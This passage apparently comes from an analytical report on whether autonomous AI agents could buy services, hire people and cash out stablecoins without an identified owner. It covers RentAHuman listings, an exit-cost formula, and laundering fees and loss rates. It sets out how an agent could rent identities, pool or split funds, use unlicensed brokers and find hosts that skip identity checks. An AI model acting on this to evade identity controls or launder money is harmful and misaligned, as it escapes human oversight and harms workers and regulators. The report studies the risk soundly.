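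Hosting companies decide how much identifying information to ask for. Some accept crypto from customers who give little more than an email address, while the large cloud companies generally want a card and often a phone number. A host deals with its customer for months, unlike a company that sells a single answer. It receives the complaints if the server sends spam or attacks somebody, so it has a reason to want the customer's name, but it can manage without one because it can switch the server off.

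An ownerless agent would probably look for a host that doesn't ask for proof of identity. If the host shut it down, the agent would need money, a backup and another company willing to host it, but it wouldn't need to convert stablecoins into bank money.

### Marketplaces where agents hire people

The website RentAHuman opened in February 2026 to let AI agents pay people for physical jobs. The Decoder's *A new platform lets AI agents pay humans* reported at the launch that workers received stablecoins after finishing a job, and suggested that the site was probably a joke. By December, RentAHuman's *Hire humans for any task* advertised more than 787,000 profiles.

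A client, or the client's agent, describes the task and the proof required, then chooses a worker. The platform holds the payment in escrow until the client approves the result. API Evangelist's *Rentahuman* says clients can fund the escrow by card through Stripe or in USDC.

If an agent pays in USDC from an unhosted wallet, the platform may be the only party able to ask who the client is. A company that holds other people's USDC in escrow might count as a crypto service provider under FATF's definition, and so be legally required to ask. That would depend on how it handles the money and on the law where it operates.

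#### Who posts the jobs

Mehta and Deshkumar (2026), in *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans*, collected the site's active public listings on February 20. YeckehZaare (2026), in *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings*, examined listings from May 31, excluding advertisements and other posts that didn't offer a task.

| | Mehta and Deshkumar, February | YeckehZaare, May |
|---|---|---|
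| Listings | 303 | 779 |
| Possible sign of an agent | 99 posted through software connections | 72 labelled as an agent or bot |
| Labelled as posted by a human | 300 | 676 |
| Cancelled | 50 | 404 |

Neither sign is reliable. A person can write a short script that posts through a software connection, and an agent can use the ordinary website as a person would. All 99 listings that arrived through software connections in February carried the label "human". In May, the 72 listings from supposed agents came from only 20 display names. Users or the platforms assign the labels, and outsiders cannot verify them.

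The founder, Alexander Liteplo, told Pérez Colomé (*Hire a human*, 2026) that most listings come from humans who run or use agents. These clients are principals in the ordinary sense, and many could presumably have paid by card.

#### Who gets paid

Listings are also poor evidence of payments. In February, 35 of the 37 listings marked "completed" showed no worker. Thirteen listings gave their price in crypto, and only three of those used USDC. A price in USDC doesn't prove that anyone paid it. Mehta and Deshkumar's figures imply that clients had filled about 295 of 12,049 available places, while workers had sent 50,953 applications.

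One of the two researchers applied for a small job, followed an Instagram page as instructed and sent in a screenshot. The client never accepted the application or paid. According to Banyan Hill, a WIRED reporter applied for several jobs and earned nothing. He also found that the option to receive ordinary money through Stripe didn't work, so he would have needed a crypto wallet.

Pérez Colomé found two jobs that were filled. In Budapest, a person was paid $70 to hold up a sign for two hours. The sign read "An AI hired me for this job", but the client was Peter Weiler, a Hungarian artist who wanted to try the site. In Porto, somebody was paid 9 euros to walk slowly in circles outside the city hall for ten minutes. The listing gave no reason, and it isn't clear who wanted this done.

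Lobstar Wilde is still the better example of an agent paying people. It gave small rewards for poems and visits to landmarks, and it didn't need a marketplace because people were already talking to it on X. It also had a known human behind it.

RentAHuman's competitors have hardly any business. YeckehZaare found one listing on a similar site, Human Pages, and none on another, GoHireHumans, which had four by August. If RentAHuman identified every client, agents would have almost no other specialised marketplace to use, though they could still email a freelancer and offer USDC.

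#### Who has to prove their identity

Workers disclose much more about themselves than clients, who could appear as just a display name with an unverified label. In 241 of the 779 listings from May, clients asked for proof that identified the individual worker, such as a face or a name. In 83, they asked for evidence of the worker's location. Photos were part of 289 listings and videos were part of 207.

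When a worker paid in USDC wants to convert it to pay rent, an exchange will ask for the worker's passport and perhaps for the source of the money, which the worker may honestly not know. The off-ramp check then works as intended and identifies the worker, who was paid to stand in a square for two hours, but it may not reveal where the money came from.

An unidentified client is a problem for workers as well as investigators. If the client rejects good work, the worker has no one to sue. Escrow helps by showing that the money exists, but the client still has to approve the work unless the platform steps in.

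### What an agent can buy without a name

The table assumes that an agent has stablecoins in an unhosted wallet and that nobody will pass an identity check on its behalf.

| What the agent wants | Can it pay without an identified person on its side? | Who can still refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Data, software or access to an AI model | Yes, from sellers that accept stablecoins without an account | The seller, any facilitator, the token's issuer |
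| Another agent's work | Yes | The other agent or its operator, the issuer |
| A server | At some hosting companies | The host, which can also switch the server off later, and the issuer |
| A short job by a person | Possibly, if the worker or marketplace accepts it | The worker, any marketplace, the issuer |
| A parcel | Rarely, because somebody has to receive it | The shop, the delivery company, the issuer |
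| Bank money from a regulated exchange | No | The exchange and the bank |
| Cash or bank money through an unlicensed broker | Sometimes, but a person still has to receive the money | The broker, any bank involved, the issuer |
| A flat, a car or insurance | Generally no | The landlord, dealer or insurer, and sometimes a public registry |

Sellers can ignore the buyer's identity when they are paid first and face no risk afterwards. A landlord needs to know who the tenant is, because the tenant might stop paying or damage the flat. The law also requires a name for some sales, even when the seller would sell without one, and a lease or an insurance policy needs a legal person to sign it.

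Price matters less than identity checks. An agent could spend $5,000 on access to AI models in small payments without giving a name, but it still couldn't get a library card if the library required identification.

Human labour is the most useful item on the list, because a hired person can do many things that the agent can't, such as receive the parcel, sign the lease or show the exchange a passport. The seller then deals with an identified customer and may have no reason to ask who is paying that person. The median price of a job in Mehta and Deshkumar's sample was $25, though most people would probably want more than that to sign a lease in their own name.

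## What it costs to get money out, and how that changes when the holder is software

An agent has no passport to show an exchange, but it might pay a person to use theirs, in which case the identity check adds a fee without stopping the agent. The agent's other costs include a broker's commission and the risk that an issuer freezes the tokens before anyone can sell them. Money will tend to leave the agent economy when the holder gains more from moving it out than the total of these costs.

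### The smallest sum worth moving

Suppose an agent, or the person behind it, holds stablecoins and wants bank money. The decision depends on five quantities:

- V, the sum held
- F, the fixed cost of an identity or intermediary, which is the same for any sum
- c, the fee rate, or the share of the money that intermediaries take
- q, the chance of losing the money on the way, for example to a freeze or a thief
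- r, what a dollar is worth to the holder if it stays inside the agent economy

If r is 0.70, the holder values a dollar inside as much as 70 cents in the bank. Leaving pays when

V(1 − c)(1 − q) − F > rV

The left side is what the holder can expect to receive after fees, losses and the fixed cost. Rearranging the formula shows that taking the money out is worthwhile when V is greater than F / ((1 − c)(1 − q) − r), provided the denominator is positive. If the denominator is zero or negative, taking the money out isn't worthwhile for any amount.

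In an invented example, F is 2,000 dollars, c is 5 percent, q is 10 percent and r is 0.70. Each dollar sent out brings in 85.5 cents on average, 15.5 cents more than it is worth inside. The holder needs about 12,900 dollars before those gains cover the fixed cost. If q rises to 30 percent, each dollar brings in only 66.5 cents, less than the 70 cents it is worth inside, so sending out any amount is unprofitable.

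| Sum held | Value if it stays | Expected value if it leaves, q = 10% | Expected value if it leaves, q = 30% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | $3,500 | $2,275 | $1,325 |
| $50,000 | $35,000 | $40,750 | $31,250 |
| $1,000,000 | $700,000 | $853,000 | $663,000 |

A tenfold increase in F, to 20,000 dollars, would raise the threshold to about 129,000 dollars, but someone with a million would still cash out. Fixed costs deter only holders of small sums, but proportional losses can also deter holders of large ones. In this example, that happens at a loss rate of about 26 percent.

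This is a problem for identity checks, because they mostly add to F. The U.S. Treasury's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* describes a criminal group that allegedly bought dozens of medical equipment companies and paid foreign nationals and others to pose as the owners. The group then submitted more than $10.6 billion in false Medicare claims. Even if it had paid each supposed owner $100,000, the disguise would have cost very little compared with the amount it claimed.

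The value of r is low for an owner who needs to pay rent in dollars and high for an agent that wants only data and access to AI models. At an r of 0.90, the agent in the example would never cash out. It might still rent a server with its stablecoins, which is also an exit, but F and c can be close to zero in that case.

### Sharing an identity, splitting a sum

If ten agents share one identity, each pays 200 dollars instead of 2,000, and the threshold falls from 12,900 to about 1,290 dollars per agent. With a hundred agents, it falls to 129 dollars. An owner with a hundred agents can also pool the agents' earnings in one wallet. If each agent has 200 dollars, the wallet holds 20,000, which is enough to make taking the money out worthwhile.

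But a shared account handles more money and may look more unusual to the exchange, and a single freeze affects everyone who uses it. If sharing between ten agents raised q from 10 to 20 percent, the threshold would be about 3,300 dollars. If it raised q above 26 percent, none of them would gain by leaving.

Some people who rent out their identities charge by the amount instead. The Washington Times (2025) quotes a US government report on Chinese students in the United States who may lend their bank accounts to launderers, usually for a fee that depends on how much money passes through. That fee belongs in c, the proportional costs, rather than F, the fixed cost. If F is zero, there is no minimum amount, and taking out even 50 dollars can be profitable if c is low enough.

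Splitting a sum lowers q only if small transfers attract less attention and investigators can't link them. If every transfer has a 10 percent chance of being lost, someone moving 100,000 dollars loses 10,000 on average, whether they make one transfer or ten. Making ten transfers does make it very unlikely that they will lose everything, which a cautious holder would value. But if discovering one transfer exposes the rest, splitting may make things worse, since investigators have ten chances to notice something.

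Suppose small transfers carry a 2 percent risk instead of 10, but each needs its own identity, which costs 2,000 dollars. The holder would end up with 73,100 dollars by splitting the money and 83,500 by keeping it together. Splitting pays only if an identity costs less than about 844 dollars. An agent can create wallets for free, but that doesn't change this result, because an exchange requires an identified customer as well as an address.

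Launderers seem to split money where splitting costs little and combine it later. Chainalysis examined Chinese-language laundering networks in a January 2026 report that Asia Times republished. Services that sell stolen crypto sent out far more small transfers than they received, with a 467 percent increase in transfers below $100. Informal OTC brokers combined many deposits into larger sums suitable for cashing out. The pattern fits the formula, but it doesn't show how much splitting reduces the risk of seizure.

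### What launderers charge and how much they lose

The best fee figures come from the laundering of drug money. A bulletin by ICE, the US immigration and customs agency, cites a Treasury example in which a Chinese money broker collected a cartel's cash in the United States and paid out pesos in Mexico for a 2 percent commission. The Center for Immigration Studies, a group that campaigns for lower immigration, cites a Reuters report that such brokers charge traffickers a few percent. It also cites a plea agreement with a commission of 0.5 percent, or roughly $240,000 on about $48 million.

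These brokers can afford low fees because they also charge the people who buy the dollars. Many buyers are Chinese citizens who want to move more money abroad than their government allows, and Reuters reported that they pay fees of up to 10 percent.

Some brokers also take on the risk. The Congressional Research Service's *Chinese Money Laundering Networks* (2026) cites Treasury findings that these brokers will pay the client even if police seize the money or someone steals it. If the broker keeps that promise, q is close to zero for the client. A broker who offers this for 2 percent probably loses far less than 10 percent of the money, unless the buyers on the other side cover the losses.

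Chainalysis found that crypto with a known criminal history sometimes sells for 10 to 20 percent below the normal rate. Part of this discount compensates the buyer for the risk of seizure, so adding a full q to it would count the same risk twice.

There are few figures for F. One operator in the Chainalysis report charged an extra 30,000 yuan, about $4,220, for long-distance trips. The Congressional Research Service describes a case in which US prosecutors alleged that a launderer used 150 companies and 170 bank accounts for about $20 million in drug money, or about $133,000 per company. If each company had cost the invented $2,000, all 150 would have cost 1.5 percent of the money.

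Loss rates are the least certain. Authorities and companies recovered 3.8 percent of the money stolen from Bybit. By contrast, the U.S. Treasury describes a forfeiture complaint for about 127,271 bitcoin that the government seized from the head of Cambodia's Prince Group, worth around $15 billion at the time. He had kept the coins in unhosted wallets whose keys he held himself. Neither case gives an average for the whole market.

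Reports of suspicious activity don't provide one either. US financial institutions reported about $312 billion in activity potentially linked to Chinese laundering networks between 2020 and 2024, but a reported payment can still go through.

The table applies some of these figures to the formula. F and r keep their invented values of 2,000 dollars and 0.70 throughout.

| Terms | c | q | Smallest sum worth moving |
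|---|---|---|---|
| Invented example | 5% | 10% | $12,900 |
| 2 percent broker, with the Bybit recovery rate | 2% | 3.8% | $8,200 |
| 2 percent broker who covers all losses | 2% | 0% | $7,100 |
| Tainted crypto at a 10 percent discount, buyer takes the risk | 10% | 0% | $10,000 |
| Tainted crypto at a 20 percent discount, buyer takes the risk | 20% | 0% | $20,000 |

With a 2 percent fee, authorities would have to take almost 29 percent of the money to make moving it out unprofitable at every size. The Prince Group seizure shows that they can take a whole fortune, but the low fees suggest that they rarely do.

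Speed is part of the reason. By late 2025, the services that sell tainted crypto took an average of 1.6 minutes to clear transfers above $10,000, according to Chainalysis. A police request that takes two days to reach an issuer would arrive long after the transfer had cleared.

### When one exit becomes more expensive

Suppose a holder can choose between two ways to get money out: the rented identity from the invented example, or a broker who requires no identity, takes 20 percent and bears all the risk. The broker is better only for sums below about 36,400 dollars.

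If stricter checks double the price of an identity to 4,000 dollars, the dividing line rises to about 72,700 dollars. People with sums between the old line and the new one switch to the broker. None of their money stays in the agent economy, because the broker pays 80 cents for a dollar that is worth 70 cents inside.

*From cash to crypto* (Minto, Kosse and colleagues, 2026), a Bank for International Settlements (BIS) paper, describes a "waterbed effect", in which pressure on one means of payment pushes crime towards another. It argues that criminals weigh the chance of detection and the likely penalty, and choose the means of payment with the lowest expected cost. Detection depends heavily on whether a bank or similar firm handles the payment.

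By this reasoning, cash carries the lowest chance of detection and unhosted crypto wallets the next lowest. But cash is hard to carry and store in large amounts, so Minto and colleagues think unhosted wallets may be more attractive.

The main example is the European Union, whose new anti-money-laundering regulation limits cash payments for goods and services to 10,000 euros. Unhosted wallets have no such limit, although a crypto service provider at either end of a transfer must assess the risk. A criminal who used to buy cars with large amounts of cash therefore has a reason to look for a dealer who takes stablecoins.

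Minto and colleagues haven't measured whether this happens, and they list an empirical test as future work. Payment Expert's *Capital controls cannot catch crypto* (2025) reports some indirect support from an earlier BIS paper, which found that limits on moving money across borders "appear ineffective" against crypto and may even go together with larger flows of some cryptoassets. Larger flows could mean that people use crypto to avoid the limits, or that governments impose limits when people are already trying to get their money out.

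The Chinese laundering networks are better evidence. Mexico restricted deposits of US dollars in 2010, which made it harder for cartels to bring their earnings home. China tightened its limits on foreign currency in 2016, which left wealthy citizens looking for dollars abroad. The networks' brokers therefore gained cartels with dollars to sell and Chinese citizens who wanted to buy them. The Congressional Research Service reports that officials see both restrictions as a cause of the networks' growth.

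Something similar has happened within crypto. Chainalysis found that fraudsters have steadily reduced their use of centralised exchanges, possibly because exchanges can freeze funds. It also found that Chinese-language networks now launder more than 10 percent of the money from one common type of investment scam. After Telegram removed some accounts belonging to Huione's marketplace, the marketplace's vendors continued operating on other platforms.

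Controls can still be useful despite displacement. If the only remaining broker took 35 percent, the holder in the example would keep the money inside, because 65 cents is less than 70. The controls have to raise the cost of every exit the holder can reach, so Minto and colleagues want regulators to treat similar means of payment alike. One of their options is a common limit on transactions, which programmers could build into smart contracts. Minto and colleagues expect this limit to be hard to enforce on unhosted wallets. An agent could also split a large payment into permitted amounts in seconds.

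### How far the comparison with criminals holds

This evidence comes from people who launder money for other people. No public case appears to show an agent hiring a launderer on its own initiative, so any conclusion about agents has to allow for how they differ from human clients.

The formula leaves out punishment, which matters a lot to human launderers. Suppose a launderer would pay 100,000 dollars to avoid prison, and goes to prison whenever she loses the money. A 10 percent risk of losing it adds 10,000 dollars to her fixed cost and raises her threshold from 12,900 to about 77,400 dollars. An agent doesn't fear prison, so its threshold stays at 12,900 dollars.

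Most agents have a principal who does fear prison, though. *SoK* describes four levels of autonomy for financial agents, and people still set the goals and limits at the highest level. But the principal may feel less responsible than someone who moves the money personally. Marino and Juels cite research suggesting that even well-meaning people are more inclined to behave unethically when an agent acts for them.

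An agent without a principal would still need a person to receive bank money, and that person could go to prison. Chainalysis found advertisements that recruit people to rent out their accounts and warn them that they bear all the legal consequences. Recruits who take the warning seriously should ask for more money, and if they do, the agent indirectly pays for their risk of prison. Whether they would charge software more than they charge a criminal is unknown.

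#### Wallets and parallel work

Agents can create wallets at almost no cost, but so can criminals, as the Bybit theft showed. Automated laundering services are already fast, while services that rely on people to transfer money from their own accounts are slower and less predictable.

An agent might reduce the cost of managing these people by recruiting and instructing hundreds of them at once, but it would still have to pay each of them. Hundreds of accounts run by copies of the same agent might behave so similarly that an exchange could detect them together. Nobody has measured either effect.

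#### Clean money and dishonest brokers

An agent that earned its stablecoins honestly has an advantage over a thief. Informal brokers advertise "White U", meaning USDT with no criminal history, often at prices above the market rate. Their customers include people trying to avoid currency controls, and Chainalysis found that many of these brokers also deal with known launderers. An agent with clean tokens might sell them at a premium, which would make c negative. The premium is documented, but there is no evidence yet of an agent collecting it.

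On the other hand, an agent may be easier to cheat. Criminals can't sue each other, so the marketplaces where they meet offer escrow and customer reviews. An agent could use both, but it would have little recourse if a broker kept the money. It might also give the money away by mistake, as Lobstar Wilde did. Too few cases of such errors are public to estimate their share of q.

#### Computing costs

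A thief can leave stolen money untouched for years, but an agent has to keep paying for a computer to run on. If its host takes only cards, the agent must find a person or a card provider every time it runs short. These payments are small, so fixed costs take up a larger share of them.

An agent avoids those costs if its host accepts stablecoins, but it is still conjecture that an ownerless agent could earn enough to pay a host for long. The host can also switch the agent off, a form of control with no close equivalent for a human launderer.

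#### Dependence on USDC

Measurements show that x402 depends on USDC, so Circle could raise q for most agents that use the protocol, while criminals can choose from more tokens. Agents might switch to another token if freezes became common, but this is conjecture.

With the invented fee and value of r, cashing out would remain worthwhile unless Circle froze more than 26 percent of the money on its way out. Much of the money being cashed out presumably belongs to agents with honest principals, who would probably abandon USDC long before freezes reached that level.
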